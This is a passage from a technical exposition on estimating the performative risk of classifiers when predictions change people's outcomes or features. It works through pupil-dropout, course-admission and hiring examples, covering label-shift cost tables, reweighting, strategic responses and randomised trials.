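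Some performance measures, such as the share of post-deployment dropouts that the model flagged, are not averages of a loss over people. In the pupil example, when help halves dropout, the estimate of this share is 150/300, or 50 percent. Both counts are unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias that shrinks as records accumulate. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is harder to estimate because it contains an absolute value. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibration error has no unbiased estimator even in the simplest setting.

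With several classes, a table of transition probabilities replaces the flip rates. Let $T^{(k)}_{jl}$ be the probability that someone with original label $j$ ends up with label $l$ after receiving prediction $k$. The new probability of label $l$ is $\sum_j p_j(x)\,T^{(k)}_{jl}$, where $p_j(x)$ is the old probability of label $j$. The cost of a record with prediction $k$ and original label $j$ is

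$$c(k,j) = \sum_l T^{(k)}_{jl}\,\ell(k,l),$$

which for zero-one loss is $1 - T^{(k)}_{jk}$. Every linear rule that turns valid probabilities into valid probabilities has this form, since row $j$ is just the new distribution for someone who was certain to have label $j$.

For example, suppose pupils can graduate on time, graduate late or drop out. A prediction of "late" triggers a study plan, which gets 40 percent of would-be late graduates through on time and turns half of the would-be dropouts into late graduates. The expected error of predicting "late" is then 0.4 for an original late graduate, 0.5 for an original dropout and 1 for someone who would have graduated on time anyway. Under ordinary test error, these values would be 0, 1 and 1. Filling in the tables takes a lot of evidence, because two classes need 4 numbers, three need 18 and five need 100.

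### A shift that halves the odds

Logistic regression expresses effects as odds ratios, so an analyst may well read that help "halves the odds" of dropping out. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, and halving them changes $p$ to

$$g(p) = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

A label shift might lower a 50 percent risk to 33 percent but a 90 percent risk only to 82 percent. This shift is reasonable, but an analyst can know it exactly and still have no unbiased estimate.

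To see why, suppose the candidate flags everyone, and compare two populations. In the first, every pupil has $p = 0.5$. Deployment halves the odds, so a third of them drop out and the performative risk is 2/3. In the second, half of the pupils are certain to drop out and half are certain to stay. Halving the odds doesn't change these probabilities, so half still drop out and the performative risk is 1/2. If no feature value appears twice, and the two kinds of pupil are scattered among the feature values without any pattern, the pre-deployment records look the same in both cases, with distinct pupils, about half of whom dropped out.

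To sketch the proof, let the features take $M$ equally likely values. In the second population, a fair coin toss for each value decides whether all pupils with that value drop out or all stay. If the $n$ pupils in the sample have different features, their outcomes are independent fair coin tosses in both populations. The chance that any two share a value is at most $n^2/(2M)$. The average of an estimate that always lies between 0 and 1 can therefore differ by at most $n^2/(2M)$ between the two populations, where the average for the second also runs over the coin tosses that created it. The average of an unbiased estimate would have to differ by $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$, which is impossible if $M$ is greater than $3n^2$. For 1,000 records, that means more than three million feature values, and 22 yes-or-no features have about 4.2 million combinations.

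More records don't help while repeats stay rare. The true values in the two cases differ by 1/6, but any estimate has nearly the same average in both, so its bias is about 1/12 or more in at least one of them. The same comparison rules out an unbiased estimate for every other curved shift. A population in which everyone has probability $p$ of dropping out produces the same records as one in which a share $p$ is certain to drop out and the rest are certain to stay. Any estimate therefore has the same average in both populations, and it can be unbiased in both only if $g(p)$ lies on the straight line from $g(0)$ to $g(1)$.

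The argument assumes that estimates stay between 0 and 1, that feature values rarely repeat, and that the analyst knows nothing about how $p(x)$ varies with $x$. The last assumption is probably the easiest to drop, because most analysts would be willing to rule out a population like the second, where pupils with nearly identical files have opposite outcomes for no reason.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) uses a similar construction to prove a limit on estimating individual probabilities. Suppose features never repeat, and a method must produce intervals that contain a new person's $p(x)$ at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the population. If $p(x)$ is 0.5 for everyone, the intervals will have an average length of at least 0.95, however many records there are. So without further assumptions, we can learn almost nothing from the data about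 any one pupil's probability. The PER avoids this problem because a linear shift only requires averages of $p(x)$ over large groups.

A curved shift also depends on which features $x$ includes. Suppose half the pupils in a group each have a 10 percent chance of dropping out and the other half each have a 90 percent chance. Halving each pupil's odds lowers the group's dropout rate from 50 to 43.5 percent, but halving the group's overall odds lowers it to 33.3 percent. An odds ratio from a study that adjusted for twenty features is therefore the wrong one for a $p(x)$ based on three. With a linear shift whose constants are the same for everyone, the two calculations give the same result.

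### What repeated observations add

If several pupils share the same features, more shifts allow an unbiased estimate. The probability of a particular sequence of $n$ outcomes with $k$ dropouts is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, a polynomial in $p$ of degree $n$. The average of any estimate is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$.

The converse also holds, and *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the unbiased estimate of $p^k$ with the lowest variance. If $t$ of $m$ pupils dropped out, it is

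$$\binom{t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ pupils in which everyone dropped out. With three dropouts among five pupils, 3 of the 10 possible pairs qualify, so the estimate of $p^2$ is 0.30. Squaring the observed share would give 0.36, which is too high on average.

An unbiased estimate is therefore possible with one pupil per feature value if the new dropout probability is a linear function of the old probability $p$, and with two pupils if it is quadratic. Suppose help prevents a share $p/2$ of dropouts, so it works better for pupils at higher risk and $p$ becomes $p - p^2/2$. An analyst with two pupils at the same $x$ can assign the pair 0 if both stayed and 1/2 otherwise, which gives an expected value equal to the new probability.

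A shift that halves the odds still has no unbiased estimate, because the resulting probability, $p/(2-p)$, is not a polynomial in $p$. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) cites the odds themselves as a textbook example of the same problem.

These limits apply when the number of observations is fixed in advance. *A debiased Bernoulli factory and unbiased estimation of a probability* (2025) describes unbiased estimates of non-polynomial functions that use a random number of trials. A simple version works for halved odds. It draws pupils with the same features one at a time, tosses a fair coin for each, and stops at the first pupil who did not drop out or whose coin landed tails. The estimate is the number of pupils drawn before that one. Each pupil drops out and gets heads with probability $p/2$, so the expected count is $(p/2)/(1-p/2) = p/(2-p)$.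 However, the procedure could need any number of pupils with the same features, and a school has a limited number of records.

Repeats are also rare when the features can take many values. If 1,000 records have feature values drawn uniformly at random from 10,000 possibilities, the expected number of matching pairs is about 50. With 4.2 million possibilities, it is 0.12. When some values are more common than others, the matching pairs come mostly from the common ones, so the pairs don't represent the population unless the analyst reweights them.

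Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that intervals for the average outcome at a given $x$ can be valid for every population and still shrink towards zero width as records accumulate, but only if the number of feature values that cover most of the population is well below $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of records. The intervals can therefore shrink even when most values never appear in the records. Their method starts from a guess at $p(x)$ and checks it at the values that appear at least twice. They use the spread of the outcomes at those values to estimate how much of the gap between the guess and the observed average is noise. Subtracting the noise gives an unbiased estimate of the guess's squared error.

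### Fitting the baseline probability for a curved shift

The usual alternative is a plug-in estimate. The analyst fits a model $\hat p(x)$ to old records, applies the curved shift to the fitted probabilities, and averages the resulting error probabilities over the sample. Kirev and colleagues do something similar in their credit and income experiments. They fit a random forest to estimate $p(x)$ and then simulate the shifted labels. For a linear shift, they could have randomly flipped the recorded labels without fitting a model, but that method doesn't work for a curved shift.

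Two kinds of error bias a plug-in estimate in opposite directions when the curve bends upwards, as $p/(2-p)$ does. Noise in the fit biases the estimate of the new dropout rate upwards by roughly $\tfrac12 g''(p)$ times the variance of $\hat p(x)$. At $p = 0.5$, this bias is about 0.75 percentage points if the analyst estimates $p$ from 20 similar pupils, and about 0.15 if they use 100. Too much smoothing makes the estimate too low, because it treats pupils at 10 and 90 percent as if they were all at 50 percent.

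How fast these errors shrink depends on what the analyst assumes, and Barber lists typical rates. If a logistic model with a fixed number of features is correct, the average error of $\hat p(x)$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. If the analyst assumes only that $p(x)$ changes gradually with $x$, a nearest-neighbour fit with $d$ features has an error of order $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. With ten features, halving that error would take about 4,000 times as many records.

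A correction makes the estimate much less sensitive to a poor fit. On records that played no part in fitting $\hat p$, replace $g(\hat p(x))$ with

$$g(\hat p(x)) + g'(\hat p(x))\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y=1\} - \hat p(x)\big).$$

The corrected estimate follows the tangent to the curve at $\hat p(x)$. Because the tangent is a straight line, replacing $p(x)$ with the label adds no bias. The remaining bias is the gap between the tangent and the curve at $p(x)$. If the true probability is 0.5 and the fit gives 0.6, the plain plug-in value is too high by 0.095, while the corrected value is too low by 0.007 on average.

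Berta and colleagues use the same idea to estimate calibration error. Because a tangent never rises above a curve that bends upwards, their estimates are, if anything, too low on average. In tests where they knew the true calibration error of two-class models, measured as the average absolute gap, held-out estimates exceeded the true error in 13 to 34 percent of draws. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same data exceeded it in 69 to 98 percent of draws.

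Even without a fitted model, the four counts in the pupil example show that the performative risk is between 0.25 and 0.31, ignoring sampling error. The 400 flagged pupils had a dropout rate of 75 percent. Halving the odds would lower that rate to 60 percent if they all had the same risk (the upper limit), and would leave it at 75 percent if every outcome were certain (the lower limit). A fitted model can narrow this range. If it correctly splits the flagged pupils into 200 with an average risk of 90 percent and 200 with an average of 60 percent, the upper limit falls to 0.30.

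Help that halves the probability instead of the odds gave a PER of 0.40. A plug-in bias of half a percentage point is small compared with that difference and with the PER's standard error of 1.3 points. So if the evidence supports a curved shift, it is better to accept a small bias than to force the shift into a linear form, at least when there are enough records to fit $p(x)$ well. A linear form is fine for rare outcomes. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, halving the odds gives 2.56 percent and halving the probability gives 2.50. Keeping the PER also makes sense when there are many features and few records, and the curve is nearly straight over the range of risks that matter.

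### The reverse problem in learning from noisy labels

Work on noisy labels relies on the same linearity to get from corrupted labels back to the loss on clean ones. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula for two classes. A true label of 1 flips with probability $\rho_{+1}$ and a true label of −1 with probability $\rho_{-1}$. For a prediction $t$ and an observed label $y$, their corrected loss is

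$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label.

The division makes undoing label flips harder than applying them. Suppose 40 percent of labels flip in each class. The corrected zero-one loss is −2 if the prediction matches the observed label and 3 if it doesn't. These values are five times as far apart as the original 0 and 1, which magnifies sampling error. If predictions cause the same flips after deployment, the losses in the PER are 0.4 and 0.6, only a fifth as far apart as the original values, which reduces sampling error.

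*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links negative losses to overfitting when an analyst trains a model by minimising the corrected risk. The PER is never negative, though minimising it can still lead to overfitting.

Flip rates can vary with the features in both problems. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes corrections that use a separate transition table for each $x$, much as the effects above depend on grade. Under performative shifts, unlike in the standard noise problem, the flip rates also depend on which classifier the analyst is evaluating, since a pupil's rates change when a new candidate flags that pupil.

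This difference also prevents an analyst from tuning the rates by cross-validation. Natarajan and colleagues can tune theirs that way because the noisy labels contain evidence of the noise. Pre-deployment data were recorded before anyone received a prediction, so they contain no evidence of how people respond to one. An analyst who picked the four constants with the lowest PER would always end up with self-fulfilling predictions and an estimated risk of zero.

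## Estimating the risk when features change as well

The PER no longer works if people respond to a predictor by changing their features, because the old records then contain the wrong mix of people. Suppose a training course used to admit everyone, but now plans to admit only applicants who score at least 60 on an entrance test. Someone who would have scored 57 may study harder once they know about the cutoff. Fewer applicants will then score 57, and more will score 60.

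The course has old records of each applicant's score and whether they finished. To estimate how often the cutoff will be wrong, an analyst can change each record to match what that applicant would have done in response to the cutoff, or keep the records unchanged and give more weight to the kinds that will become more common.

### Moving each record

To change the records, the analyst needs a response rule, which specifies the features that each person will have once the predictor is in use. Research on strategic classification usually derives this rule from costs and benefits. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study predictors that accept anyone whose weighted sum of features reaches a cutoff. They prove that the only people who change their features are those close enough below the cutoff for acceptance to be worth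 the cost. These people move exactly onto the cutoff by changing whichever feature raises the sum at the lowest cost.

Suppose every applicant to the course would study up to ten hours to get in, and each extra point takes two hours. Applicants who would have scored 55 to 59 now study until they reach 60. Suppose also, as in the table, that studying for the test doesn't affect who finishes the course.

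| Score in the old records | Applicants | Finished | Wrong decisions on old records | Wrong decisions after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 55 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 55 to 59 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| 60 or above | 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **420** | **240** | **280** |

The ordinary test error is 0.24, but the estimated performative risk is 0.28. The course no longer turns away the 80 people in the middle group who would finish, but it admits the 120 who won't.

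If $T_h(x)$ is where someone with features $x$ ends up, the estimate is

$$PR_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(h;\,T_h(X_i),\,Y_i\big).$$

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, call this average the empirical strategic risk. If the response rule is correct, each moved record is a draw from the post-deployment distribution, so the estimate is unbiased for a predictor fixed in advance. Its standard error is calculated as for an ordinary error rate and is 0.014 here.

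The difficulty is knowing the rule. Geary and Gouk make the usual assumption that everyone has the same costs and that the analyst knows them. Even when the costs are known, people's moves have a simple formula only for some predictors, such as linear ones with straight-line distance as the cost. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes how training methods for other predictors rely on a separate routine to compute each person's response. Costs can also change. In the model of *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm knows what it costs people to respond to its first classifier, but that classifier affects later costs in a way the firm can't fully predict.

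People with the same score may also respond differently. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) treats the cost of an action as random because, for example, a wealthier candidate may be more willing to pay for a test-preparation course. An analyst can account for this by averaging each record's loss over the person's possible moves. If a random half of the middle group studies, the estimate for the course is 0.26.

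But if the 100 people who study include 60 of the 80 who would finish, the estimate is 0.22. So the error depends both on how many people respond and on how many of them would have finished. Bracale and colleagues learn response rates by observing how people react to several deployed models, which is not possible before the first deployment.

### Outcomes that change with the features

Studying for a test may also teach people something useful. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore distinguish two error rates. The first uses each person's original label, as in the table above. The second uses a new label, drawn from the baseline probability at the person's new features.

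Suppose 30 of the old applicants scored exactly 60, and 21 of them (70 percent) finished. If the 200 applicants who raise their scores to 60 by studying finish at the same rate, 60 of them will quit instead of 120. The estimated risk is then 0.22, lower than the test error.

To create the new labels from the old ones, Shrivastava and colleagues keep every positive label and switch a negative label to positive with probability

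$$\frac{p(x') - p(x)}{1 - p(x)},$$

where $x'$ is the person's new feature vector. If everyone in the middle group had a 40 percent chance of finishing, this would switch half of the 120 negative labels. The average error on the new labels is unbiased, but computing the switching probabilities requires the true $p(x)$ and $p(x')$. Their practical algorithm uses a fitted model instead, and its error bound grows with the error of the fit.

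The choice between 0.28 and 0.22 depends on whether people who reach a 60 by cramming are as likely to finish the course as people who score 60 without it. Old records can't settle this, because nobody in them was cramming to pass a cutoff. A small trial of the preparation could help, if the course followed the participants long enough to see who finished.

### Reweighting the records

The other method leaves the features and labels as they are. Let $w_h(x,y)$ be the importance weight, meaning how much likelier a record with features $x$ and label $y$ is after deployment than before it. Then

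$$PR(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\,w_h(X,Y)\,\ell(h;X,Y)\,\big],$$

and the corresponding average over old records is

$$PR_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_h(X_i,Y_i)\,\ell(h;X_i,Y_i).$$

Kirev and colleagues use this estimator, with zero-one loss, for shifts that change both features and labels. It is unbiased if the weights are correct and cover everything that can happen after deployment.

For the course, we again assume that studying doesn't affect who finishes, and we treat the counts as the true population shares. Before deployment, 21 applicants scored exactly 60 and finished, while 9 scored 60 and quit. After deployment these counts rise to 101 and 129, so the weights are about 4.8 and 14.3. Nobody scores 55 to 59 after deployment, so records with those scores have a weight of zero. All other records have a weight of 1. The weighted total of wrong decisions is $100 + 51 + 9 \times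 14.3$, or about 280, which gives the same estimate of 0.28.

However, reweighting has a standard error of 0.044, compared with 0.014 for moving the records, because nine old applicants now represent 129 people. Reweighting would need more than nine times as many records to be equally precise.

Reweighting fails completely if scores are continuous. A fifth of the applicants would score exactly 60, but almost no old applicant would have had that score, so no weights could reproduce the new distribution. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the same kind of pile-up at the cutoff for any cost that rises steadily with the distance moved.

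Moving the records avoids this problem. An analyst can apply the cutoff to any score, even one that nobody had before, and each person keeps their label, so the old and new features don't need to overlap. If outcomes change with the features, though, the analyst needs $p(x')$ and must extrapolate when the old records contain nobody like $x'$.

Reweighting is more useful when an analyst knows how proportions will change but not which people will change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers doctors who change how often they order a test for healthy and for sick patients. If the share of sick patients who get the test rises from 20 to 40 percent, the weight is 2 for sick patients with a test and 0.75 for those without. The analyst doesn't have to decide which additional patients will get the test, as long as they resemble the patients who already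 got it.

Importance weights are usually estimated by comparing a sample of the new population with the old one, but no sample of the new population exists before deployment. With estimated weights, the risk estimate would also no longer be guaranteed to be unbiased, since *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) reports that no unbiased estimator of the weights is known. In a randomised trial, the analyst sets each person's chance of receiving a prediction, so the weights are known exactly.

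### The push-forward model and its gradients

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, describe feature shifts in general as a movement of data points. If $U$ is a person's data before deployment and $\theta$ contains the predictor's parameters, the data afterwards are $\varphi(U;\theta)$. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution a push-forward of the old one. The performative risk becomes

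$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\varphi(U;\theta);\theta)\,\big],$$

which an analyst can estimate by moving old records. This requires knowing $\varphi$ but not the distribution of $U$, since the records are a sample from it. Because $U$ can include the label, the rule may move people differently depending on their outcome. For classification, Cyffers and colleagues mostly assume that only people in the unfavoured class move and that labels stay fixed.

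They also assume that $\varphi$ is smooth and invertible. The course's response rule is not invertible, because it changes five different scores to 60. They need these conditions to compute gradients, but a simple average over moved records does not require them.

A gradient shows how the risk would change after a small change in the predictor's parameters, and training methods use it to determine their next step. Part of the gradient comes from the resulting change in the data. The older score-function method estimates this part by multiplying each record's loss by the derivative of its log density with respect to $\theta$, which statisticians call the score. This derivative is the rate at which the record's importance weight changes, so the method is reweighting applied to very small shifts. Cyffers and colleagues instead differentiate the loss along each record's movement.

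The difference in precision can be very large. In their example, the data are normally distributed with $d$ features, the loss is half the squared distance between the data and $\theta$, and deployment shifts the mean. Both estimates are unbiased, but the variance of the score-function estimate is larger by a factor of at least

$$\frac{d^2 + 6d + 8}{4}.$$

With ten features, this factor is 42. Subtracting the best possible constant from the loss reduces the factor to 6, but it still grows in proportion to the number of features. In an experiment with seven features, the score-function method was too unstable at some noise levels to train a classifier.

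The score-function method also requires a formula for the density, and its estimate is biased if that formula is wrong. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) still uses the method, with a distribution whose parameters the algorithm estimates from data collected under the current model.

It is therefore worth moving records instead of reweighting them to get a more precise estimate, but only if the response rule is right. Cyffers and colleagues also tried learning the strength of the shift during training, and got results close to those for a known shift. But learning it took roughly as many deployments as there were features, so it doesn't help an analyst who hasn't deployed anything yet.

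### The error bound for reweighting

Kirev and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 bounds the error of a predictor chosen by minimising the reweighted risk. It relies on the following assumptions:

- Any kind of record that can occur after deployment had a positive chance of occurring before it. The technical term is absolute continuity.
- The analyst knows the weights, and none exceeds a constant $M$.
- A record's weight depends on the predictor only through the prediction for that record. This condition appears in the proof and not in the paper's list of assumptions.

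Let $\hat h$ be the predictor in a class $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest estimated risk. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$PR(\hat h) \le \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} PR(h) + 4M\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + 4M(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$ measures how well predictors in the class can fit random labels, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The appendix gives a version of the bound with somewhat smaller constants. In both versions the largest weight, $M$, multiplies the whole error term, so doubling $M$ requires four times as many records for the same guarantee.

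For a single fixed predictor, the weighted losses lie between 0 and $M$, so the 95 percent margin from Hoeffding's inequality is $M$ times as wide as for the PER. With 1,000 applicants and a largest weight of 14.3, that margin is 0.62, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate. The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is 0.086, but it relies on a normal approximation that is less reliable when nine records have so much influence on the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work likewise assumes that the weights are bounded, or unbounded but known exactly.

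The third assumption is surprisingly restrictive. An applicant who would have scored 58 is rejected on that score whether the cutoff is 60 or 70. But the weight of such a record is 0 when the cutoff is 60, because everyone with that score studies, and 1 when the cutoff is 70, because 70 is out of reach. The theorem doesn't apply to the course because the weight changes even though the prediction stays the same.

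If the score is the only feature and the class contains every possible cutoff, the assumption rules out any feature shift that depends on the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff rises from 60 to 61. Under the assumption, only the weight of records with a score of 60 can change, since every other score gets the same prediction. The weights must average 1 under both cutoffs, so the average weight at 60 must also stay the same. Repeating this for each score shows that the distribution of scores can't depend on the cutoff. Label shifts can still depend on the prediction. The estimate for one fixed predictor remains unbiased without the third assumption, which only matters for the bound over a whole class.

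### Correcting the hiring example

Kirev and colleagues illustrate reweighting with their example of candidates who prepare for a firm's known interview questions. The candidates' features initially follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. Where $h(x) = -1$, candidates prepare, so the distribution changes to one with mean $\mu_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. The chance that a candidate with $h(x) = 1$ is suitable falls from $p(x)$ to $a\,p(x)$.

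The paper gives a weight of $a$ to every record with $h(x) = 1$. This is correct if the candidate was suitable, since $a\,p(x)/p(x) = a$. For an unsuitable candidate, the weight should be

$$\frac{1 - a\,p(x)}{1 - p(x)}.$$

This is the case that matters, because accepting a suitable candidate has a loss of zero. Suppose the firm accepts everyone, features don't change, and $a = p(x) = 0.5$. After deployment, a quarter of the candidates are suitable, so the performative risk is 0.75. Half of the old records have $Y = -1$, so the correct weight of 1.5 gives an estimate of $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, while the printed weight of 0.5 gives 0.25.

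The correct weight depends on the unknown $p(x)$ and, if $a$ is below 1, grows without limit as $p(x)$ approaches 1. The example therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's requirement of known, bounded weights, but this doesn't affect the theorem itself.

The repair is to use weights only for the features and let the cost table handle the labels. If $v_h(x)$ is how much likelier the features $x$ are after deployment, and $c(h(x),y)$ is the cost for the prediction and the original label, the estimate is

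$$PR_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_h(X_i)\,c\big(h(X_i),Y_i\big).$$

This estimate is unbiased under a linear label shift, as long as $v_h$ is correct. In the small case above, a suitable candidate contributes $1 - a = 0.5$ and an unsuitable one contributes 1, which average 0.75. The calculation doesn't require $p(x)$. The variance is a ninth as large, because each record contributes 0.5 or 1 instead of 0 or 1.5.

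The constants in the paper's example don't match its weights. The example sets $a_3 = a_4 = 0$, which would mean that no rejected candidate is suitable, but the weights leave the labels of rejected candidates unchanged, which corresponds to $a_3 = 1$ and $a_4 = 0$. An analyst who wants to leave those labels unchanged should use the constants $(a, 0, 1, 0)$ in the cost table.

The feature weights need a correction as well. The paper uses a weight of 1 where $h(x) = 1$, and the ratio of the new normal density to the old one where $h(x) = -1$. Suppose interview scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, prepared candidates have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, and the cutoff is 50. The accepted half contributes 0.5 to the average weight, and the other half contributes 0.11, the share of the new distribution below 50. The average is therefore 0.61 instead of 1, because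 the weights leave out prepared candidates who now score above the cutoff.

One consistent version of the story is that every initially rejected candidate prepares and gets a new score from the second distribution. If $q$ is the share of such candidates and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the old and new densities, the feature weight is

$$v_h(x) = \mathbf{1}\{h(x)=1\} + q\,\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)}.$$

These weights average 1. They depend on the predictor through both $q$ and $h(x)$, so the theorem's bound still doesn't apply, but the estimate for a fixed predictor is unbiased.

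As Kirev and colleagues note, the density ratio is bounded if $\sigma_2 < \sigma_1$. The bound can still be large. With the numbers above, the ratio peaks at about 5. It peaks at about 15 if the new standard deviation is 9, and is unbounded if the new standard deviation is 10.

### Checking the weights

Correct weights average 1 over all records, including those with zero loss, because both distributions have a total probability of 1. Some methods for estimating weights from data enforce this. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) forces learned weights to satisfy such identities and notes that earlier methods typically did not.

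The average weight won't be exactly 1 in a sample. For the course, its standard error is about 0.05, so an average of 0.95 is no cause for concern. In the hiring case where the firm accepts everyone, the printed weights average 0.5, which reveals the mistake. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilise the estimate, would hide the mistake, because it gives $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, which is the ordinary test error and looks plausible.

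Wrong weights can also average 1 by chance, so checking groups separately is useful. For example, the response rule predicts that 230 of every 1,000 applicants will score exactly 60, so the weighted share of applicants with that score should be close to 23 percent.

A second check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For the course it is 322 out of 1,000. This number ignores the losses, so an analyst should also look at how much of the estimate comes from a few records. In this case, nine applicants account for 46 percent of it.

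Effective sample size falls quickly when many features shift at once. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and deployment moves the mean of each by half a standard deviation. With one feature, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 780. With ten features it is about 80, and with twenty about 7.

A sample can also contain none of the important records. If only one old applicant in 1,000 scored exactly 60, but a fifth of all applicants will move there, records with that score have an average weight of about 200. A sample of 1,000 then has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. In that case, the weights average about 0.8, and none is larger than 1. The effective sample size of about 800 looks reassuring, so the low average is the only warning. Capping large weights would make estimates from other samples less erratic, but it would also bias them,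 because it undercounts the people those weights represent.

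## Measuring the effect of predictions with a randomised trial

Every estimate so far assumes we know how people respond to a prediction. Kirev and colleagues leave shifts based on randomised experiments to future work. A school that doesn't know the four constants of the linear label shift has to show some predictions and observe the outcomes.

The school can measure the effect of predictions in a randomised trial, without deploying the candidate. A coin toss decides whether each pupil gets a flag, and the school responds to each flag as it would after deployment. The candidate doesn't have to exist yet, because it plays no part in the trial. The school can use the results to detect whether predictions affect outcomes, to measure the constants for the PER, or to estimate a candidate's performative risk directly.

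Kim and Perdomo introduced the term outcome performativity in October 2022 for predictions that change outcomes but not features. Two months earlier, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) had studied the same kind of shift in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They wanted to know the average outcome of people with features $x$ if someone set their prediction to $\hat y$, regardless of what a model would have predicted for them. A randomised trial sets predictions this way when it assigns them by coin toss.

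A trial measures the effect of one particular response to a flag. If flagged pupils get weekly tutoring during the trial but only a letter home after deployment, the trial's results will not apply to deployment. The school therefore has to set the response in advance and record what help each pupil got.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that people respond to the prediction, not to the model behind it. In a trial, this holds only if teachers treat a coin-toss flag like any other. If they know the flags are random, they will probably take them less seriously, and the trial will underestimate the effect.

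### Detecting an effect

Comparing pupils whom an existing model flagged with those it didn't flag doesn't isolate the effect of the flags. A good model flags pupils who were already more likely to drop out, so the groups' outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the flags. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). OPAB gives each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, records the outcome, and counts the outcomes in each group. It then compares the groups with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions, and reports an effect if the p-value is at most 0.05.

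They also derive a sample size. Let $\alpha_0$ be the outcome rate among people who receive the prediction 0, $\alpha_1$ the rate among people who receive 1, and $\bar\alpha$ the average of the two rates. After some simplification, the number needed in each group is

$$N = \chi^2_\delta\,\frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2},$$

where $\chi^2_\delta$ is the value that the test statistic must reach, 3.841 for a threshold of 0.05. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the fraction is $0.495/0.01 = 49.5$, so $N$ is about 190.

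This sample size is too small for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum. They derived the formula by putting the average counts into the test statistic and setting the result equal to the critical value. With 190 people per group, the expected difference is therefore just large enough to be significant. The difference in a real sample is about as likely to be smaller than expected as larger, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the expected difference has to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes $(2.80/1.96)^2$, or about 2.04, times as many people.

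| Outcome rates in the two groups | People per group by the formula | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 190 | 390 |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 750 | 1,530 |
| 0.40 and 0.41 | 18,500 | 37,800 |

As an effect gets smaller, the number of people needed to detect it quickly becomes impractical. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that need more people than a trial can enrol.

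They work out the sample size under three sets of assumptions about how predictions affect outcomes. In the simplest, which they admit is unrealistic, the outcome depends only on the prediction, so everyone has the same $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. In the model-based class, a linear model determines each outcome from the person's features, and a prediction has the same effect as moving those features some distance towards one outcome or the other. People near the model's boundary therefore change outcome more easily than people far from it, who may not change at all.

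In the misclassification-based class, a prediction matters only if it differs from the desirable outcome for that person. If it differs, the person still gets the desirable outcome with probability $\gamma_0$ or $\gamma_1$, depending on which outcome that is. Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations use the original label as the desirable outcome. With that choice, the class is a linear label shift with constants $(\gamma_0,\ 1-\gamma_0,\ \gamma_1,\ 0)$, in which predictions can only be self-fulfilling, so a dropout flag that leads to effective help doesn't fit it.

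The sample size in all three classes depends only on the two groups' overall outcome rates, although the paper gives a separate, longer formula for the last class. For example, if half of the people have each desirable outcome and $\gamma_0 = \gamma_1 = 0.8$, the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, and both formulas give 48 people per group.

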